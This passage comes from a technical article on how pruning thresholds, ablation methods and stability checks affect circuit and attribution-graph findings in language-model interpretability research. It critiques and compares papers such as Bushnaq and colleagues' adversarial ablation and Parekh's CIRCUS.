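The result depends on what happens to the removed parts during pruning. In the simpler version, the program switches them off completely. In the stricter version, it tries combinations in which each removed part can be off, partly restored or fully restored. Some combinations are random, and others come from an adversarial search for the one that most reduces the probability of the word. A part can stay out of the graph only if the model still predicts the word reasonably well under these combinations.

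Suppose a graph keeps one part that contributes 2 to the output and removes two others that contribute 6 and −6. Switching off both leaves the output at 2, so the simpler version treats them as unnecessary. But restoring only the −6 part changes the output to −4. The model needs each part to balance the other, and the stricter version would keep both.

### Six parts or 150

Given the first three words of the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The simpler pruning leaves a graph of six subcomponents with a simple explanation. Four carry information from "princess" to "lost" that the subject is female, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The stricter pruning leaves 150. The table shows the probability of "her" when Bushnaq and colleagues ran each graph and treated the removed parts in different ways.

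| Treatment of the removed parts | Six-part graph | 150-part graph |
|---|---|---|
| Switch them off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Restore them partly, at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Restore them in a harmful combination | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The full model does use the six parts. They correspond almost exactly to the most important parts of the two main routes in the larger graph, and removing just one of them from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". They also produce "her" after "The lady lost". But Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts don't suppress the routes to other words. The simpler test doesn't reveal this because it switches those routes off too.

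Random combinations were not a good substitute for the adversary. A graph pruned with random restoration alone had 14 parts, and its probability for "her" also fell below 0.0005 under harmful combinations.

For "The prince lost his crown", one method again left six parts and the other again left many more, this time 160. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only the six parts from the prince graph, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model may default to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. If so, a full explanation of "her" has to include both where "her" comes from and how the model overrides "his".

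In the second case, the model is given "< u , v" and predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. The simpler pruning leaves 14 parts and the stricter one leaves 158. Both graphs include two parts that help the model choose an angled bracket over other kinds. Removing these two parts from the full model lowers the probability to 0.046, so the small graph again shows something the model uses.

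Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the attention output parts of layer 1, the second of the four layers, at the position of "v". In the full model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they made the same change to the 158-part graph with everything outside it switched off, the probability stayed at about 1.0, as if layer 1 didn't matter. With harmful combinations of the outside parts restored, it fell to 0.021.

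Both tests used the same 158 parts, and the full model provides an independent comparison. The simpler test was wrong about layer 1 even though the graph included the relevant parts. With most competing routes switched off, the remaining ones were probably enough to produce the bracket without layer 1.

The difference in graph size is harder to interpret. For the princess prompt, the penalty for keeping parts was about 11 times as high in the simpler pruning, so the gap between six and 150 doesn't come only from how removed parts were treated. For the bracket prompt, the penalty was only twice as high in the simpler pruning, but the stricter graph was still 11 times as large.

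The goal of the pruning also matters. The program was set to make "her" as likely as possible, not to match the model's own probability of 0.586, so discarding anything that favoured other words helped it meet that goal. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative goal, which is to match all of the model's probabilities at that position. This would penalise a graph for making "her" too likely, but they don't report results for these cases using it.

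### Enough to produce the answer

The parts in the small graphs exist, the model uses them, and they can produce the answer when everything else is off. But it is a mistake to conclude that the model produces the answer with these parts alone, or that the parts outside the graphs make no difference.

Researchers often test circuits with two scores that measure less than a full account. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a version in which the program replaces parts of the model with their average activity over many texts. The first score is

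(result of the circuit − baseline) / (result of the full model − baseline)

where the baseline is the result after replacing every part. This score is called faithfulness, although it compares only results, not how the model computes them. The second score, completeness, does the same calculation for what is left after replacing the circuit itself. (This differs from the completeness score of Ameisen and colleagues, for which higher is better.) A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

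These scores would reveal the error in the example with 26 inputs. With a baseline of 0, the 14 visible inputs have a faithfulness of 5.84/2, or 2.92, and the other 12 give a completeness of −1.92. But the scores don't reveal the problem in the example with parts that contribute 2, 6 and −6. The first part alone gives 2, the same as the full model, and the other two together give 0. A circuit with only the first part therefore gets perfect scores, even though it leaves out two parts that are each three times as strong.

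A model can also have more than one sufficient circuit for the same task. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes a method that learns which edges to keep, starting from random settings. Twelve runs on GPT-2 Small produced circuits of nearly the same size that reproduced the model's output about equally well. For most pairs of circuits, only 50% to 70% of the edges found in at least one of the two were in both. At 60%, two circuits of 100 edges each share 75. Some of the edges they don't share are probably interchangeable, so a reader who saw only one circuit could mistake an arbitrarily chosen edge for a necessary part of the mechanism.

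### When a test is too strict

An adversary can also make unimportant parts look important. Suppose the model isn't really using 1,000 parts, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01 at random. Most of these effects cancel out, so their total is usually only about 0.3. But an adversary that switches off only the 500 positive parts lowers the output by 5. Judged by that result, all 1,000 parts would seem to matter, even though random removal would almost never pick exactly those 500.

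Bushnaq and colleagues raise this objection themselves and limited the adversary to reduce the problem. During pruning for a single prompt, the adversary can set values only for subcomponents that were in use on that prompt, and the others get random values. In their pronoun tests, it also had only four steps to find a harmful combination. Some of the 150 parts may still be in the graph only because they guard against combinations that would never occur in practice.

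A stronger adversary can make even the full set of subcomponents produce output far from the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the difference using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations and 40.2 after 320 steps. The 150-part graph isn't a complete account either, since harmful combinations lower its probability for "her" to 0.443.

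They have no fully satisfying answer to how strict the test should be, but they suggest requiring an explanation to hold for changes that people might realistically make to the model. By that standard, the layer 1 result is still a serious failure of the simpler test, because removing part of a layer to see what changes is an ordinary experiment.

### From learned selection to thresholds

Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects much of the research on circuits, wherever a method chooses parts by switching off the rest. But their evidence comes from a learned selection, not a threshold. A learned selection can search many combinations for one that produces the desired word unusually well, which favors dropping nodes that oppose that word. A cumulative threshold ranks nodes by influence without checking whether the selected nodes could produce the output, so it lacks this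 bias against opposing nodes.

We can therefore only infer that threshold pruning misleads in the same way. The arithmetic shows that it can when opposing contributions are small and numerous, but not how often real attribution graphs have such contributions. An influence threshold will keep a single strong part that works against the answer, while learned selection might remove it. The experiments also used one small model, and subcomponents may behave differently from features.

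Threshold pruning shares one weakness with the simpler test, which is that neither shows what happens when only some of the removed parts are present. A researcher could test this on a threshold-pruned graph by keeping its features active and changing different combinations of the features outside it. If the answer changed easily, the graph would be missing something important, even if its own features passed every ablation test.

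### How the ablation method changes the score

Even without an adversary, researchers must choose what replaces a removed part. They can set its activity to zero, use its average over many prompts (mean ablation), or copy its activity from a different prompt (resample ablation). *CircuitKIT* (2026), a set of tools for finding and testing circuits, allows all three in its definition of faithfulness.

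Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices matter. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same method. For example, the studies differed in whether they replaced whole nodes or single edges, and whether they did so at every token or only at some.

Miller and colleagues then retested the best-known circuit, which other researchers had worked out by hand for the name task in GPT-2 Small. The score is the circuit's lead for the correct name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the full model's lead. The original researchers had reported 87%, using mean ablation of nodes at specific tokens. Replacing edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Replacing edges at specific tokens, which best matches how the original researchers described their circuit, gave a median well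 over 100%. Replacing parts at every token lowered the scores, and resample ablation tended to give lower scores than mean ablation. Some combinations of choices produced scores below 0%, which means the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 3. Averaging the leads first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 300%, which average 175%. Miller and colleagues found the same tendency in real data, along with a few prompts that scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts, so high and low errors partly cancelled out across prompts, much as opposing inputs do within a graph.

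They also used a toy model that was compiled from written instructions rather than trained, so they knew exactly how it worked. The model calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every text of a given length. The edge therefore appears unnecessary in a resample test, which copies in activity from another text of the same length and leaves this information intact. It appears essential in a zero test, because setting the edge to zero destroys the information.

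Three automatic methods based on resample ablation seemed to make mistakes when the correct answer was defined as the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead defined it as the edges needed under resample ablation, all three methods found those edges perfectly.

Both answers are reasonable because the two ablations test different things. In the name task, zero ablation tests everything the model needs, including whatever tells it that a name should come next. Mean ablation keeps that information in place and tests how the model chooses between the names. A claim that some part is unnecessary therefore makes sense only if the reader knows which test was used. The subcomponent method changes the weights directly, so researchers don't have to choose a replacement activity, but they still have to choose which combinations of parts to try removing.

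### Testing on a scrambled model

One way to test whether a method detects mechanisms that don't exist is to run it on a model that can't have them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the emotions in the photographs because the researchers deliberately hadn't corrected for the number of tests.

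The paper proposes that researchers studying AI models run a similar check by scrambling a model's weights, applying the same method to the scrambled model and seeing whether the results for the real model are clearly better. It cites cases where several types of method, including circuit discovery, produced plausible explanations of random networks.

Selection alone can produce useful behaviour. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) argues that a large enough untrained network should contain a smaller network that performs well. If each subnetwork has a probability q of working well and there are S of them, the probability that none does is roughly (1 − q)^S. If q is one in a million and S is ten million, that probability is less than one in 20,000. Even a network with 24 parts has almost 17 million subsets of those parts. The argument is idealised, but it shows why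 a learned selection that produces the right answer needs a control.

Conmy and colleagues ran such a control for circuits. They used a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer, and a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley". They shuffled some of the weights, which destroyed this ability but kept the typical size of the activity in each layer. Then they used each method to look for a part of the shuffled model that behaved like the original model.

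All the methods did much better on the trained model, so they were picking up something real. But two of them also had some success on the shuffled model, mainly when they set removed parts to zero. One of these learns which parts to keep, and the other keeps the attention heads with the highest estimated importance, which is closer to a threshold. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

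*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a weaker control. It compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size from the same model, and every circuit outperforms all 100. This shows that the selected edges are better than chance, but not that the method would have failed on a model without the mechanism.

Readable labels aren't good evidence of a mechanism either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from language models with randomized weights got automatic interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A pruned graph could therefore have sensible labels on every node even if the connections between them meant little.

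A cutoff can also make two models seem to share a mechanism. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares the ten highest-ranked attention heads in a dense model with those in a 75% sparse one. The overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in a list, which was the same for both models. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to about 0.028, or less than one shared head on average.

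Nobody appears to have published a scrambled-model control for attribution graphs pruned with a cumulative threshold. Pruning would produce a graph even for a scrambled model, because the program keeps the top 80% of the influence whatever the model is doing. A useful control would train features on the scrambled model and compare its pruned graphs with the real ones for size, completeness and ablation results. Passing wouldn't prove that the real graphs were right, because a graph can depend on what the model has learned and still leave out the parts that suppress other answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a similar check for methods that score a model's inputs necessary but not sufficient.

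## How can a reader tell a stable result from an effect of the threshold?

A reader can check a pruned graph simply by changing the threshold and seeing which edges stay. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) turns this check into a procedure for attribution graphs. The procedure adds only about 0.2 seconds per prompt because it calculates the full graph once and repeats only the pruning.

### Counting how often an edge survives

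The program prunes the same graph under several settings, each with one threshold for nodes and one for edges. It gives every edge a stability score, the share of settings under which the edge survives. An edge that survives seven of nine settings scores 0.78. Edges that survive every setting form the core, or consensus. Parekh calls edges that survive at least half the settings, but not all, "contingent" and recommends reporting them as possible alternative routes. Edges that survive fewer than half the settings count as noise.

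The idea comes from stability selection, a statistical method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010. It repeats an analysis on random subsets of the data and looks for variables that are selected repeatedly. Under certain assumptions, it limits the share of false discoveries. Parekh varies the analyst's settings instead of the data and acknowledges that this guarantee no longer holds, so a score of 0.78 doesn't mean the edge has a 78% chance of being real.

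Counting how many settings an edge survives adds nothing if the analyst loosens the node and edge thresholds together. Each graph then contains the one before it, so the only edges that survive every setting are those in the tightest graph. Parekh tried three nested settings of this kind, with node/edge thresholds of 0.6/0.95, 0.8/0.98 and 0.9/0.99. On every prompt, the consensus graph was identical to one of the three.

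A reader can test a result by filtering the graph twice, once with a strict threshold for nodes and a loose one for edges, and once with the reverse. For each threshold, the program keeps the smallest set of nodes or edges that reaches the chosen percentage of the influence. In the small invented graph for the answer "Austin", the first setting uses 90% for nodes, which removes "say Dallas", and 98% for edges. The second keeps all nodes and uses 90% for edges.

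| Edge | Nodes 90%, edges 98% | All nodes, edges 90% | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" to "Austin" | Kept | Kept | 1 |
| *Dallas* to "Texas" | Kept | Kept | 1 |
| "say a capital" to "Austin" | Kept | Kept | 1 |
| *capital* to "say a capital" | Kept | Kept | 1 |
| *capital* to "Texas" | Kept | Removed | 0.5 |
| "say Dallas" to "Austin" | Removed | Kept | 0.5 |
| *Dallas* to "say Dallas" | Removed | Kept | 0.5 |

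Neither graph contains the other, and the core of four edges differs from both. But pruning the graph once, at 90% for both nodes and edges, leaves the same four edges. In a large graph, the core could differ somewhat from the result of a single pruning, because the program recalculates the scores after it removes nodes. Parekh counts how often the consensus matches the result of one of the settings used, but doesn't report whether any setting used the strictest value of both thresholds, so it's unclear how much the consensus differs from a single strict pruning.

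### How the consensus performed

Parekh tested the method on short factual prompts about capitals, arithmetic and trivia, 50 with Gemma-2-2B and 20 with Llama-3.2-1B. Across nine crossed settings, the average overlap (Jaccard index) between two graphs of the same prompt was 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. The index is the number of edges in both graphs divided by the number in at least one, so at 0.33, two graphs of 100 edges each share about 50. The settings were meant to differ, but they still had a large effect for such simple prompts. The consensus matched a single setting on eight of the Gemma prompts and none of the Llama prompts.

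The main claim is that the consensus core is about 40 times smaller than the union but explains a similar amount, where the union contains every edge that survives at least one setting. The figure seems to come from an analysis with three settings, in which the core had 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union. An appendix gives a core of the same size for nested settings. In that case, the core is the graph from the strictest setting and the union is the graph from the most lenient, so the 40-fold reduction may simply be the difference between a strict threshold and a lenient one.

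The influence figures are also doubtful. Parekh reports that this core retains 78% of the total and that the contingent edges carry 45%. The paper defines the influence a set of edges retains as its share of the summed absolute weights in the full graph. No edge is both core and contingent, so the two shares should add up to at most 100%, not 123%.

Another result doesn't fit the definition. A random 2.5% of the union's edges should hold about 2.5% of its weight, so a core with roughly 80% should score higher than a random set of the same size every time. With nested settings, it scored higher on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts, even though the random score was averaged over ten draws. The published numbers may come from a different measure than the one defined, so neither percentage is safe to quote as a share of influence.

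A test on the model itself provides better evidence. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activity of the core's nodes with their activity from a prompt with a different answer, then measured how far the model's scores moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for the core, 6.8 for the same number of random nodes, and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence to the core's. The core's shift was 57% of the 34.2 produced by replacing all the nodes in the union.

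The core clearly contains nodes that matter. But if influence is a useful guide, the nodes with similar influence should have done better than random ones, and Parekh doesn't explain why they did worse. The same gap of 17.8 between the core and the nodes with similar influence appears in the summary of the three-setting analysis. If those settings were nested, the core in this test was the tightest graph, and the result is no evidence that counting across settings helps.

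### Stable edges and necessary edges

Edges that survive every setting usually do so because they are strong. In an analysis with 25 settings, Parekh found that the average influence of edges surviving all of them was about 70 times that of edges surviving only one. Stability is therefore largely another way to rank edges by influence, and it has the same weaknesses as influence scores. For example, fast scoring undervalues the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small. If a strict setting removes them, they can't be in the core, and a reader might dismiss them as noise.

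"Noise" is a misleading label for the weak edges of an attribution graph, because their weights come from a calculation that gives the same result each time, at least for the simplified stand-in model. In a brain network, by contrast, a weak edge may come from measurement error. An attribution edge that survives few threshold settings is weak, but that is no reason to think it is false.

A consensus can even be less accurate than some of the graphs it comes from. In the earlier example of cancelling inputs, the error was largest at the strictest threshold, 60%. A consensus of the graphs at 60%, 80% and 95% is the same as the 60% graph, so it has the same error.

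In the analysis with three settings, Parekh found a Spearman correlation of 0.29 between an edge's stability and the estimated effect of ablating it. That analysis allows only three different stability scores, so the correlation was unlikely to be very high, but the result is still weak support for treating stability as a measure of importance.

The best single setting for each prompt also beat the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of the 20 Llama prompts. Parekh objects that nobody knows the best setting in advance. The consensus came within about 2% of the best setting's retained influence, though this comparison relies on the doubtful measure.

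Stability scores are still useful as a warning. If an edge disappears at a slightly stricter setting, researchers should test it separately before basing their main conclusion on it.

### Looking for a plateau

A reader can also plot a graph's size against how much it explains and look for the point where adding nodes no longer helps much. There may be no such point, as with the acronym prompt that Ameisen and colleagues pruned at four thresholds. Curves based on the model's output can also be very uneven.

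Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured the error of circuits of different sizes on single sentences. In one task, the model chooses between singular and plural verbs after a phrase such as "The book on the table". The researchers changed "books" to "book" and compared the shift in the circuit's preference with the shift in the full model's. An error of 0 means the two shifts were equal. For one sentence, a circuit of 31 edges had an error of 0.267, but the error rose to about 80 as the circuit grew, so someone who stopped at 31 edges would have had a good score by luck.

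To avoid this, Wu and colleagues use the largest error at a given size or any larger size. They also found that the largest errors usually came from sentences where the full model's preference hardly shifted. If the model's shift is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the gap is only 0.2, but dividing it by the model's shift gives an error of 20. Researchers should therefore report the gap as well as the ratio.

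Researchers can choose the threshold using examples for which the correct graph is known. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) did this with graphs of conversations between people and AI systems. The nodes are turns, and the edges link a claim to the earlier turns it depends on. The program keeps an edge if its score is at least a set fraction of the highest score at the same node. With a fraction of 0.85, a node whose strongest edge scores 0.10 keeps edges that score at least 0.085.

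Tang and colleagues tried different fractions on 190 labelled claims and measured the results by F1, which is high only if most of the edges kept are correct and most of the correct edges are kept. For the two main scoring methods, F1 varied by less than 0.025 between fractions of 0.65 and 0.90. Using the rule at all made a much bigger difference. With one of these methods, keeping the three strongest edges at each node gave an F1 of 0.490 without the rule and about 0.736 with it. They then applied the fraction of 0.85 to more than 3,500 other claims.

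This is better evidence of stability than a survival count, because the labels don't depend on the threshold. But language models produced the labels, and people reviewed a sample and settled the cases where the models' labels differed most. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they measure agreement with these labels, not with what happened inside the model. Researchers have comparable reference answers for circuits only in special cases, such as toy models compiled from written instructions.

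### Repeating the search with other prompts

Pruning one graph in several ways can't show whether another prompt would lead to a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied circuits built from edge scores averaged over many prompts. They used a bootstrap, which draws new datasets at random from the original prompts, repeating some and leaving out others. They repeated the search on 100 such datasets for each of three models and three tasks, and the average overlap between circuits was 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72 of the 128 distinct edges they contain between them.

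Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average overlap, 0.80. Changing the method could have a much larger effect. In one case, changing both how the program combined scores across prompts and what it substituted for removed activity left an overlap of only 0.086 with the reference circuit.

The circuits in that comparison were very small, with three to 33 edges, so a few borderline edges made a large difference. Many also explained the model poorly. On two of the three tasks, their predictions differed from the model's on about 70% to 80% of prompts, so their instability isn't surprising. But some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect.

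Wu and colleagues found that a model can use different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task. In GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates for matching a verb to its subject fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. This doesn't necessarily contradict the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts, because they averaged scores over whole datasets and didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

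An average over both groups of templates may describe neither of them well. Applying a circuit from one prompt to another can also be risky. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit found on one sentence to try to make the model favour plural verbs in a different sentence, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. They also developed a better way to score edges, which made circuits from different samples of the same data at least as similar as the standard method did, but it can't merge circuits that are really different.

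Before concluding that a circuit fails on new wording, researchers need to know how much its score varies by chance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates this by resampling a set of 200 test prompts twice and comparing the circuit's faithfulness on the two samples. Over 2,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of the differences was between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points for sequence-completion tasks. A five-point drop on rephrased prompts may therefore be due to chance.

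Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, come closer to the original idea of stability selection, because they vary the data. Their program deletes examples at random, finds a circuit from those that remain, and repeats this many times. It labels each part "in" or "out" if nearly all the runs agree, and otherwise makes no decision. If each example has a probability p of being deleted and the required share of votes is τ, the labels should stay the same after up to r changes to the dataset, where

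r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p at 0.9 and τ at 0.95, r is 5. Adding, removing or replacing up to five examples would then not change any of these labels, apart from a small chance of error because the number of runs is limited. On GPT-2 Small, the circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than those from the standard method, with equal or better accuracy.

The guarantee doesn't cover errors in the method that finds the circuits. A method that always scores the S-inhibition heads too low would leave them out of nearly every run, so the program would certify them as "out".

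All these checks can miss a part that pruning removes every time. Finding such a part requires testing what was removed, for example with Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial ablation.

### Moving the slider until the picture looks right

A slider lets people try dozens of settings, and they may stop at one whose result makes sense to them. An experiment with ordinary charts shows why this is risky. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) had 28 students explore artificial data about shoppers or sleep for up to 15 minutes, using a program that drew and filtered charts. They asked the students to report only reliable observations. Because the researchers had generated the data, they knew which patterns were real, and they found that over 60% of the reported insights were false.

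Looking at many charts makes false insights more likely. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ten tests on data with no real effects. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

The students reported five or six insights each, but they also made about 22 unreported comparisons. When the researchers tested only the reported insights on the same data, about 11% of the findings that passed were false. When they also corrected for the unreported comparisons, this fell to about 5% or 6%, close to the result with fresh data. The number of comparisons that find nothing therefore affects how much readers should trust the ones that seem to succeed.

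The 60% figure may be too high for careful work. Sarma and colleagues point out that the students faced no penalty for false insights and that their charts didn't show uncertainty. They cite another study, with more focused questions, in which at most 25% of the answers were wrong.

In one experiment, people looked at 12, 16 or 20 charts at once and had to pick out the profitable sales regions, with rewards that depended on their decisions. People who saw confidence intervals or probability curves did better on average than a statistical test with no correction for multiple comparisons, while those who saw only the data points did worse than the test.

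Moving a slider on an attribution graph is somewhat different, because the edges aren't random noise and neighbouring positions show almost the same graph. Trying 20 positions therefore amounts to far fewer than 20 independent tests. But a reader can still try settings until a familiar story appears, such as a clear route from *Dallas* through "Texas" to "Austin", and then mistake its neatness for evidence. A graph viewer could make this less likely by drawing edges with low stability scores more faintly, so that readers see which parts of the graph depend on the setting.

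### What to report with a pruned graph

A reader can't judge or reproduce a graph from the threshold alone. In *DifFRACT*, the same threshold left graphs of very different sizes. Researchers should therefore report the number of nodes and edges before and after pruning, both thresholds, the score used for ranking, the exact stopping rule and any limit on how many nodes the program explored. They should also report how much of the input the visible nodes explain, and which nodes they removed or grouped by hand.

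Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the setting, including how many others they tried and whether they chose it before or after interpreting the graph. For each edge the conclusion depends on, the report should give the range of thresholds at which the edge stays in the graph. Nested settings work well for this because the only aim is to find when the edge disappears.

A claim about a whole task needs results from more than one prompt. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap between circuits found from resampled data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. The measure weights all edges equally, so a circuit could fail because its minor edges change, even if its important edges stay the same. Since a model can use different circuits for different prompt templates, researchers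 should also report results for each template separately.

For the most important nodes, researchers should report the signed sum of the removed inputs, to reveal any cancellation. They should also explain how they tested the removed parts and what they replaced them with. Without such a test, they can claim that the visible parts contribute to the answer, but not that the removed parts are unimportant.
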